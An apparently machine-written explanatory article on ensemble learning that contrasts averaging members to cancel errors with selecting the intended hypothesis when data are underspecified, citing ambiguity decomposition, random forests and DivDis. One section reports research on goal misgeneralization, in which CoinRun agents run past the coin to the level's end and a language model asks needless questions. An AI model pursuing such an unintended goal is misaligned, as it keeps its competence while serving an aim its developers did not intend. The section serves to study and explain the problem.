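# Ensemble diversity for averaging away errors and for selecting the right hypothesis

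## Two reasons to train several models

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects training data, such as correctly labeled photographs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The finished model is in effect a rule for turning inputs into answers, and researchers call it a hypothesis because it is a guess at the true rule behind the examples. Many algorithms start from random numbers and go through the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data gives a somewhat different model.

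An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. The members are usually separate models, but they can also be output heads, which are final layers on top of one shared network. An ensemble can produce a single answer in several ways. Suppose three members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 that a photograph shows a cow. The uniform average weights them equally and comes to 0.7. A majority vote counts only each member's most probable answer, so "cow" wins by two to one. Selection uses one member for every input and drops the others. The choice of member relies on information that was not in the training data, such as a few new labels.

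Averaging and voting are the older uses of ensembles. Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, reported that ensembles are often much more accurate than their individual members, provided the members are accurate and diverse. "Accurate" here means only better than guessing, and "diverse" means that the members make different errors on new inputs. Members can differ for two unrelated reasons, and the right use of the ensemble may depend on which reason applies.

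### Sampling error

Suppose a set of photographs shows both cows and camels on every kind of ground, including grass, sand, snow and barn floors. Only one rule fits them all, which is to identify the animal and ignore the background. A model trained on a few thousand such pictures will learn approximately this rule but still make mistakes, perhaps because the sample had few cows seen from behind or because the random start left the search slightly off the best rule. Another training run will make mistakes on different pictures. These mistakes are sampling error, in the broad sense that covers both the finite sample and the random start.

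Such slips can behave almost like pure noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The fully trained networks averaged 94.42% on the test images, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Almost none of that gap reflects a real difference in quality. When Jordan split the test images into halves and took the top quarter of runs on one half, those runs beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. Jordan estimates that over unlimited new images of the same kind, the accuracy of the runs has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, so the network with the highest test score leads mostly by luck.

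The individual mistakes look random as well. Of the networks, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did.

Combining the networks does improve accuracy. When Jordan trained networks on the same fifth of the data, they averaged 87.5% individually, and a large ensemble of them reached 89.8%. The ensemble was still much less accurate than a single network trained on all the data, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between members, and all of them lacked the same pictures.

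### Underspecification

If the photographs instead show every cow on grass and every camel on sand, the rules "read the animal" and "read the background" both score perfectly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this case to motivate a method for choosing among rival rules. Such data are underspecified: several rules fit them equally well but disagree on other inputs. The rule the designers wanted, here "read the animal", is the intended hypothesis. A rival hypothesis, here "read the background", fits the training data just as well but differs from the intended hypothesis elsewhere. A conflict input is one on which the intended hypothesis and at least one rival give different answers, such as a photograph of a cow on sand.

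*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives an earlier, slightly milder version of the example. Most of the cows, but not all, stand in green pastures, and the trained network fails on cows photographed on sandy beaches. The few exceptions in the training data are evidence against the background rule, and the strict version contains no such evidence.

More data of the same kind would shrink sampling error, but it doesn't help choose between these two rules. A million more cows on grass would fit both, and so would any test set drawn from the same source. Lee and colleagues formalize this with the set of all rules whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two rules in that set give nearly identical answers on data from that distribution, so no sample from it, however large, gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

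The problem does not need noise, or neural networks, or even many parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrate it with a textbook model of an epidemic, fitted to simulated data that the same model had generated. In the model, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

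where N is the population, S the number still susceptible, β the transmission rate and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts fix that difference and nothing more. Take β = 0.6 with D = 2, or β = 0.2 with D = 10. Both give growth of 0.1 a day and fit the early curve equally well. But the peak share of people infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, with R = βD, which works out at about 1.5% for the first pair and 15% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose predicted peaks lie orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it happened to start.

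*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives the clearest demonstration that trained language models can score alike on an ordinary test and still generalize differently. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. A model can do well on sentences like those in the training set by answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. To distinguish this shortcut from a grasp of syntax, McCoy and colleagues used pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on those pairs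 ranged from 0% to 66%.

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best of the 100 runs had not cleanly learned the intended rule. Disagreement on conflict inputs suggests that the data did not determine which rule to learn, but it does not prove that any member learned the intended one.

The usual test score doesn't help much in finding the better member either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different stand-ins for clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied widely on people outside that population, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was 0.135.

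In real systems the two kinds of error occur together. In Jordan's own results, for example, the true accuracy of 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. On the sketches, a typical batch of 50 runs contains two networks more than a point apart. Jordan leaves the cause open. Underspecification would produce this pattern, since photographs alone may not determine whether a network should rely on shape or texture, but the measurement cannot establish that it did.

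### The same structure in goals

The models discussed so far only label things. In reinforcement learning, a model, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The training experience can also fit more than one rule in this setting, and these rules are naturally described as goals.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random places, creating levels that are the counterpart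 of the cow on sand. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal that worked as well, or nearly as well, as the intended one in training. It can happen even when the reward is correct, as in CoinRun, where the reward was always for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore separates it from goal misspecification, where the developers gave the system an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted.

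Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same thing in a language model without any reinforcement learning on the task. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, where nothing is unknown, Gopher replied "What's 6?" Asking for whatever is missing fits the ten dialogues, and so does always asking at least one question. (The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, so the intended rule was not even wholly absent.)

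Designers will often fail to list the rival hypotheses in advance. For example, "reach the end" only loosely describes what the CoinRun agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent continued straight through it in all 114 runs that reached the wall, which suggests the agents had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall". The original levels don't distinguish between those two goals either.

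The rival goals also don't have to fit the training data perfectly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show how imperfect the fit can be in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the reward is scaled so that the return from a level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always follows the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, it can therefore produce such an agent when α is no larger than ε. In practice, though, even a small α may help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

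The obvious fix is to add conflict inputs to the training data. If designers can identify those inputs and label or reward them correctly, they should probably do that instead of training an ensemble. Training several models becomes worth considering when designers can't do this, or when conflict inputs appear only in use.

### Noise or information

An ensemble can reveal an open question only if its members differ on it, and often they don't. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary training favours simple rules, so members that differ only in their random start may all learn to rely on the background. Langosco and colleagues saw their agents' behaviour repeat across random seeds, so such agents would vote firmly for running past the coin. Repeated answers from a single language model can also agree. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for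 each deliberately underspecified programming task, and on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks in one benchmark all ten programs behaved identically. Those are ten samples from one trained model rather than ten ensemble members, but in both cases agreement is weak evidence that the instructions were clear.

But suppose the members do differ. One classifies by the animal and gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.95 for the cow on sand, while another classifies by the background and gives it 0.05. Their uniform average is 0.5, which neither rule would produce. If both members had approximated the same rule with errors in opposite directions, 0.5 would be a reasonable estimate for an unclear picture. Here the picture is clear, but it is unclear which rule the designers intended.

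Dietterich's case for ensembles does not distinguish averaging away errors from selecting the right hypothesis. Its first reason for combining models is that too little data leaves many hypotheses equally accurate on the training set, and averaging them lowers the risk of choosing a wrong one. Dietterich adds that with a large sample, typically only one hypothesis keeps much weight. This is true when the photographs show cows on every sort of ground. If the cows appear only on grass, both rules keep their weight however large the sample is, and the advice to average equally good hypotheses then applies to hypotheses that are not approximations to one another.

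Some researchers treat disagreement between ensemble members as noise and average it away. Others treat it as information about which rule is meant, so they find inputs on which the members disagree, get a label for one of them, and keep the member that predicted it correctly. In the example of the cow on sand, one label is enough to identify the right member.

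## The case for averaging: different errors cancel

Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and one answers 7 while the other answers 15. Their squared errors are 9 and 25, which average 17. The mean of the two answers is 11, and its squared error is only 1. This is 16 less than the average for the individual answers, and 16 is also the average squared distance of the two answers from their mean, since each is 4 away from 11.

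Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that the subtraction always works out this way. They call the average squared distance from the mean the ambiguity of the ensemble. To see why the result holds, write fᵢ for the output of member i on some input, f̄ for the mean output of all M members, and y for the true value. Each member's error splits into a step from the member to the mean and a step from the mean to the truth:

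fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

Now average over the members. The factor f̄ − y is the same for all of them, and the deviations fᵢ − f̄ sum to zero by the definition of a mean, so the middle term vanishes. Rearranging what remains gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

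The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus the ambiguity term. Since the ambiguity term can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree.

The theorem requires only that the error be squared error and that the combined output be the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby also allow unequal weights, as long as the weights are positive, sum to one, and stay the same in every term. The members can be trained in any way, and they need not be accurate or have independent errors. The identity holds for each input, so it also holds on average over any collection of inputs.

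The result depends on both premises. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, object that people often cite it to explain why all ensembles work, when for squared error it fails under any way of combining the outputs other than averaging. The median is a counterexample. If three members answer 0, 0 and 3 and the truth is 2, their average squared error is 3, but the median answer of 0 has a squared error of 4.

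The ambiguity term does not contain y, so a developer can measure it on inputs without labels. Because the ensemble's error is never below zero, the members' average error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. Wide disagreement on an input therefore guarantees that the members' average error there is large, although they can also agree on a wrong answer. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed requesting labels where the ambiguity is largest. They tested this with five small networks learning a square wave, starting from a single example and repeatedly adding the most ambiguous of 800 random inputs. The ensemble ended up with clearly lower error than one that received random examples, and its results varied less from run to run. Here disagreement shows where the training data are thin, and the whole ensemble trains on the new labels.

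### Insurance against a bad pick

The theorem's "average member" is a relevant baseline when several members score equally well on all the available data. A developer who picks one of them at random will, in expectation, get the members' average squared error. Averaging all their predictions lowers that error by the ambiguity and avoids the risk of picking one of the worse members.

Dietterich's statistical argument for ensembles is a version of this reasoning, and he illustrates it with a diagram. A large outline encloses all the hypotheses that the learning algorithm could return, and a smaller one inside it encloses those that are accurate on the training data. Four of the accurate hypotheses, h₁ to h₄, are scattered around the true rule, f. Any one of them may be some way from f, but their average lies near the middle of the group and so near f.

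The ambiguity decomposition makes the diagram precise. Each hypothesis can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its outputs on every input. The squared distance from the average point to f equals the hypotheses' average squared distance from f minus their average squared distance from the average point. This holds wherever f lies, but the average point comes close to f only if the hypotheses lie on different sides of f, as in Dietterich's drawing. If they all lie on one side, the average point does too, though its squared error is still lower than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen hypothesis.

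The Bayesian form of this argument weights each hypothesis by its probability given the training data. That probability is proportional to how well the hypothesis predicts the data multiplied by its prior probability (its probability before seeing the data). Dietterich says this weighted vote is optimal, given the available information, when the true rule is drawn from the set of hypotheses according to the prior. Dietterich concedes that this condition is demanding, since researchers often choose the set and the prior for convenience and know they are inadequate.

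Dietterich gives two further reasons for combining models, neither of which depends on a shortage of data. First, training usually improves a model by small local steps and can get stuck, so combining runs from several starting points may come closer to the true rule than any single run. Second, a weighted sum of several hypotheses may match the true rule even when no single hypothesis the algorithm can express does. For instance, a decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to divide the input space into boxes. A combination of many trees can follow a slanted boundary much more closely than one tree of ordinary size.

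In Dietterich's experiments, votes of 200 partly randomized decision trees did significantly better than a single tree on some data sets and about equally well on the rest. That is a good record for a safeguard if its only drawback is extra computing time.

### What survives repeated training

The ambiguity decomposition describes members that already exist. To predict what an ensemble will gain before training it, a developer needs to know how its members would vary if training were repeated. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, answered this by splitting the ensemble's expected squared error into bias, variance and covariance, plus any noise in the labels themselves. At one input with a fixed true value y, the formula is

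E[(f̄ − y)²] = (E[f̄] − y)² + (1/M)V + (1 − 1/M)C

E is the expectation over endlessly repeated training, where each repetition draws a new training set of the same size from the same source and retrains all M members. The first term is the bias, the squared gap between the truth and the ensemble's average answer over all repetitions. V is the variance of a member's output across repetitions, averaged over the members. C is the covariance between two different members, averaged over all pairs, and it measures how much they err in the same direction in the same repetition.

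The fractions 1/M and 1 − 1/M come from counting pairs of members. The variance of a mean of M outputs is 1/M² times the sum of the M² covariances between them. M of these covariances pair a member with itself, so they are variances, and together they contribute V/M. The other M(M − 1) pair two different members and contribute (1 − 1/M)C.

This formula also requires squared error and a plain mean. It doesn't require independence, but it shows how much independence helps. Take V = 1, C = 0.3 and no bias. One member has an expected error of 1, ten members have 0.37, and a hundred have 0.307. Adding more members never brings the error below 0.3. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* also notes that the variance term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of estimators, while the covariance term remains unless the estimators are nearly uncorrelated. The covariance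 term vanishes if each estimator learns from its own independent data set.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all members share, whether they count as bias or covariance. How they are classified depends on what changes when we imagine repeating the training. Jordan's small-sample networks, for example, all lacked the same photographs. If each repetition draws new photographs, the resulting errors vary between repetitions but affect all members together, so they count as covariance. If the photographs stay fixed and only the random seed changes, the members vary independently and C is zero, so the same errors count as bias.

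The formula also helps explain why ensembles are often built from members that are individually erratic. Wood and colleagues predicted California house prices with regression trees, which are decision trees that output numbers. They used bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One tree, at most 8 levels deep | 0.47 |
| 30 bagged trees, at most 8 levels deep | 0.35 |
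| 30 bagged trees of unlimited depth | 0.30 |
| Random forest of 30 trees | 0.28 |

Trees of unlimited depth fit the peculiarities of their training sample, so they vary more from one training run to the next than trees of limited depth. A random forest adds still more randomness to each tree. But variance is the part of the error that averaging can remove. In Wood and colleagues' larger ensembles, disagreement among the trees cancelled almost all of the variance, and nearly all the remaining error was the trees' bias.

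### Votes and correlated voters

Classifiers often output only a label, and labels can't be averaged, so ensembles of classifiers commonly take a majority vote. The theory of such votes goes back to a theorem about juries and assemblies that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

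With p = 0.7, three voters are all correct with probability 0.343, and exactly two are correct with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven voters, the figure is about 92%. By the same theorem, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

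Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. They used held-out data to choose good networks, then reduced the remaining error with ensembles of similar networks. Dietterich credits them with the requirement that members be accurate and diverse. Members only need to be more accurate than guessing, because in a choice between two answers that puts p above one half.

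Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. Suppose that on a random half of the questions all voters copy the same voter, and that on the other half they judge independently. Each voter is still right 70% of the time, but a majority vote of three is now right 74.2% of the time instead of 78.4%. Adding more voters can't raise this above 85%, because on half the questions there is effectively only one voter.

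Networks trained in independent runs can still fail to make independent errors, as Condorcet's argument requires, because some inputs are harder than others for every run. Most of Jordan's networks got one of the two test photographs right, but little more than a third got the other right. A vote among many such networks would almost certainly get the first photograph right, but it would get the second wrong unless the mistaken votes were spread thinly over several of the ten classes. Voting helps on inputs where most members are right and hurts where most share a mistake, so the total gain depends on how many inputs there are of each kind.

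Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, measured correlation instead of assuming independence. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree gets its own random draw, made independently from the same distribution. In Breiman's main experiments, the draw determined the tree's resampled training set and the few input variables available at each branch.

For an input with a known label, Breiman defines the margin as the share of trees voting for the right class minus the share voting for the most popular wrong class. The forest errs when the margin is negative. The strength s is the average margin over all inputs. With two classes it is simply 2p − 1, where p is the trees' average accuracy, so trees that are right 80% of the time have a strength of 0.6. The correlation ρ, in the two-class case, measures how strongly one tree's being right goes together with another's, averaged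 over pairs of trees. (With more classes, Breiman scores each tree +1 for a vote for the right class, −1 for a vote for the leading wrong class and 0 otherwise, and correlates those scores.) If s is positive, the forest's error rate is at most

ρ(1 − s²)/s²

The proof starts from the fact that an error requires the margin to fall at least s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, shows that the probability of this is at most the variance of the margin divided by s². Because the margin is an average over very many trees, its only remaining variance comes from what the trees have in common. This variance corresponds to the covariance term in Ueda and Nakano's formula, and Breiman shows that it is at most ρ(1 − s²).

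With s = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 18%, slightly below the 20% error of a single tree. Halving the correlation halves the bound to 9%. Raising the strength to 0.8 at the original correlation lowers it to under 6%. But for trees that are right 70% of the time, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 52.5%, which is useless to a developer because one tree has an error of only 30%. Breiman says the bound is probably loose and uses the ratio ρ/s² as a guide to design instead. Randomness in growing the trees is worth adding if it lowers the correlation enough to outweigh the loss of strength.

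The theorem assumes that the forest is large enough for the vote to have settled and that the average margin is above zero. It also assumes that strength, correlation and error are all measured over the distribution of inputs that the training data came from.

The experiments support averaging more strongly than the bound does. On all 19 data sets for which Breiman reports error rates, the forest had a lower error than its average tree. The error fell from 19.8% for the average tree to 3.5% for the forest on a task with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and from 20.6% to 6.3% on handwritten zip-code digits. Breiman was surprised that forests did nearly as well when each branch of a tree was split on a single randomly chosen variable.

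### Training members to disagree

More ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error if the networks' individual errors do not rise, so Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!" In their first attempt to increase disagreement, they trained five networks on 200 examples of the square wave, holding back a different portion from each. They hoped that the added disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. With 40 examples held back from each network, the ensemble's error was about the same as when each used all 200. In other set-ups, holding back examples could raise or lower the error.

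Negative correlation learning builds the disagreement into training itself. Liu and Yao introduced it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). All the networks train at the same time, and each has a penalty in its error function that depends on the others. The penalty multiplies the network's deviation from the ensemble mean by the sum of the other networks' deviations. All the deviations together sum to zero, so this product is just −(fᵢ − f̄)². Apart from constant factors, member i therefore tries to minimize

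(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 each member trains independently, and a larger λ rewards a member more for differing from the ensemble's mean. Brown and Wyatt recognized in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* that at λ = 1, the average of the members' losses, penalty included, is the right-hand side of the ambiguity decomposition, which equals the squared error of the ensemble's mean.

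Liu and Yao wanted accurate networks whose errors are *negatively* correlated rather than unrelated, so that one network tends to be too high where another is too low. This makes C negative in Ueda and Nakano's formula, and the ensemble can then do better than one with independent members of the same bias and variance.

Negative correlation learning makes the individual members less accurate. Suppose the true value is 10 and one of two members is stuck at 12. At λ = 1 the pair does best if the other member answers 8, which is wrong but brings the mean to 10. Used alone, that member would be a worse model than ordinary training could have produced. The method also tends to fit the noise in the training labels because, as *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* points out, at λ = 1 the whole ensemble trains as one large model that minimizes only its squared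 error.

The original method rewards members for disagreeing on the training examples, where they must also match the labels. These goals conflict because the members' average error on an input can't be smaller than their ambiguity on it, so members that all fit a label exactly can't disagree on that input. The penalty that encourages disagreement doesn't need labels, so Chen, Jiang and Yao (2019), in *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning*, also applied it to unlabeled data. They found that this improved performance when only some of the examples had labels.

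### How much disagreement is useful

For squared error, Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, described the best level of diversity as a balance between bias, variance and covariance. Wood and colleagues extended the idea to a broad family of error measures. Their main result is

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

with any noise in the labels added on top. Bias and variance here are averages over the individual members, and diversity is the ambiguity averaged over repeated training. Each error measure in the family requires its own way of combining outputs. Squared error requires the ordinary mean. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class, and it requires a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.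 Two members that give a class 0.7 and 0.97 then combine to about 0.90, where the ordinary mean would be 0.835. Developers who average probabilities in the ordinary way still have a guarantee that the ensemble's cross-entropy is no higher than the members' average, but the size of the gain then depends on which label is correct.

Wood and colleagues argue against simply maximizing diversity. The formula subtracts diversity from the error, but increasing it is guaranteed to help only when bias and variance stay fixed, and most ways of making members more diverse change those too. They trained ensembles of small networks, with 20 hidden units each, and of larger ones, with 100, to recognize handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger networks made the better ensemble because each of them was better individually.

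Diversity can seem to fully explain an ensemble's improvement over its average member when an experiment varies nothing else. Wood and colleagues found a squared correlation above 0.99 between diversity and this improvement when they only added members to the ensemble. The squared correlation fell to about 0.59 when they kept the number of trees at ten and varied their depth.

The link between disagreement and lower error is weaker still when error is measured by counting mistakes, as most people do when judging a classifier. Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question and split two to one. If the two are right, the average member has an error of 1/3 and the majority has none, so the disagreement helped. If the two are wrong, the average member's error is 2/3 and the majority's is 1, so the same amount of disagreement did harm. Wood and colleagues prove that, under any rule for combining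 the votes, the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's depends on the true labels, so it can't be calculated from the members' answers alone.

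## The case for selecting: members as rival readings of the data

An ensemble meant for averaging succeeds when its members' mistakes cancel, while an ensemble meant for selection succeeds when one member has learned the intended hypothesis, however bad the others are. The two uses therefore call for different ways of scoring and training an ensemble.

### Three ways to score the same members

Suppose the animal member and the background member classify target data containing four kinds of photograph in equal numbers. An output of 1 means "cow" and 0 means "camel". The animal member's only weakness is cows seen from behind.

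| Photograph | Truth | Animal member | Background member | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, from behind | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mean output has an average squared error of about 0.15. The animal member has an error of 0.09 and the background member 0.5, so the best-member error is 0.09. If someone can pick the better member for each photograph, the error drops to zero, because every row contains at least one correct answer.

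Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012), in *Multiple Choice Learning*, named this last quantity the "oracle" loss. It differs from the best-member error only in when the choice is made. For n inputs, with ℓ as the loss on a single input,

best-member error = minₘ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, fₘ(xᵢ))

oracle loss = (1/n) Σᵢ minₘ ℓ(yᵢ, fₘ(xᵢ))

The oracle loss can never exceed the best-member error, but the error of the mean can be larger or smaller than either. It is the largest of the three in the table. In the earlier example with answers of 7 and 15, it is the smallest, at 1, while the other two are both 9.

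The oracle loss suits tasks in which a person or a second program inspects the members' answers to every input. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues give the example of photo-editing software that offers several outlines of an object and lets the user click on the best. They trained six members to separate foreground from background. On one photograph the six outlines mislabeled between 3.44% and 53.78% of the pixels, and on another between 2.12% and 77.91%, with a different member doing best each time. Their training method alternates between assigning each example to the member with the lowest error on it and retraining each member on only its assigned examples. A member isn't penalized for a wrong answer on an example that another member gets right, so the ensemble can spread its guesses over several possible answers.

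Members trained this way tend to divide the work. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*, adapted the method to deep networks and trained four of them on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Most became specialists in a few classes, with no instruction about which. Ordinary training pushes the other way. As *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017) points out, members of equal capacity that fully minimized the usual loss would all give the same outputs. (With underspecified data, that holds only for inputs like those in the training set.)

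The oracle loss is far too easy to minimize to be useful for choosing one member to use on all inputs. Together, a member that always answers "cow" and one that always answers "camel" have an oracle loss of zero, though neither has learned anything. A member that specializes in ships and trucks is also a poor choice for photographs of frogs. Selection needs members that each account for *all* the training data but differ on other inputs.

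### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee and colleagues, whose cow and camel example is used above, built their 2022 method, DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), on this principle. DivDis needs labeled training data, unlabeled target data, and a network with a shared body and several heads, usually two. Infinitely many rules may fit the labeled examples, but the unlabeled data make the problem manageable because two rules that give the same answers on every target picture can count as one.

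Training pursues two aims at once. Each head must fit all the labeled data, which rules out specialists. At the same time, a penalty discourages the heads' answers on the target data from depending on each other. The penalty is the mutual information of each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. The shares for each head alone are p(a) and p(b), and the sum runs over all pairs (a, b).

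Suppose the target data has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time. Since p(a) and p(b) are both one half, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is log 1 and the mutual information is zero. If both heads classify by background, only two of the four pairs occur, each half the time. The mutual information is then one bit, the maximum when each head has two possible answers.

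Lee and colleagues give a counterexample to the simpler method of rewarding heads for disagreeing. A head that outputs the exact opposite of the background head on every target picture disagrees with it 100% of the time, whereas the animal and background heads disagree only half the time. Counting disagreements would therefore favor the inverted head, which still relies only on the ground. Under mutual information, the inverted and background heads score one bit, as bad as two identical heads, because the answer of one completely determines the answer of the other.

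Mutual information has a loophole of its own, because a head that answers "cow" to everything is independent of any other head. Lee and colleagues close it with an optional third term, which keeps each head's overall proportion of answers near an expected value, such as the proportion of cows in the training labels. The full training objective is

Σ (loss of each head on labeled data) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information of each pair) + λ₂ Σ (departure of each head from the expected proportions)

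where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the penalties.

Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a toy problem with points on a plane. The training points lay in two opposite quarters of a square, so either a vertical or a horizontal line would divide the classes perfectly. For roughly the first hundred steps, both heads learned much the same line as an ordinary model. Then the mutual information began to fall and the heads moved apart, until one relied on horizontal position and the other on vertical position.

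The second stage chooses a head. DivDis ranks the target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, asks a person to label the few at the top, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. The default was 16 labels. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, a single label was enough to find the better head, while labeling random images took up to 32. (Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of labels required.)

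A person can sometimes choose between heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps showing which part of a training image most affected each head's answer. Both heads gave the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle is what matters can pick the right head from that one image, using knowledge of the task that the training labels did not contain.

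### A test with birds

Waterbirds is a standard test whose images show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. Of the 4,795 images in the original training set, 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed those images to make Waterbirds-CC, in which the background predicts the label perfectly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies worst. A model that relies only on the background would score near zero, and guessing would score 50%.

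| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Better member of an ordinary ensemble | 36.0% |
| DivDis, with one head chosen | 82.4% |

Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble gained only 1.2 percentage points. The labels that identified the right DivDis head were almost no help here, because training from different random starts had not produced a member that had learned to identify the bird.

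However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection from that of averaging. DivDis also trained on unlabeled target images, which the ordinary ensemble did not use, and Lee and colleagues give no result for averaging the two DivDis heads. The test does show that selection can work very well once training has produced a suitable member. With only 4 target labels, DivDis also beat two other methods that adjusted a single model with 128.

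Results elsewhere were more mixed. In a version of the sentence-pair task where negation words such as "never" always gave away the answer, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 22.8% for an ordinary model to 71.5%. On celebrity portraits in which wavy hair always coincided with high cheekbones, it reached only 67.1%, below the ordinary model's 71.9%. Chest X-rays were a more natural case, because many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place and a model can learn to spot the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis slightly improved the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, from 0.717 to 0.737.

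Covering several rival rules at once is harder. Lee and colleagues also built images from four tiles (a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle). In training, each tile predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best head for the digit rule reached 99.4%. The best for the vehicle rule reached only 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and their listed upper bound of 68.7%. If the vehicle had been the intended feature, no number of labels in the second stage would have helped much.

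### Covering the space of solutions

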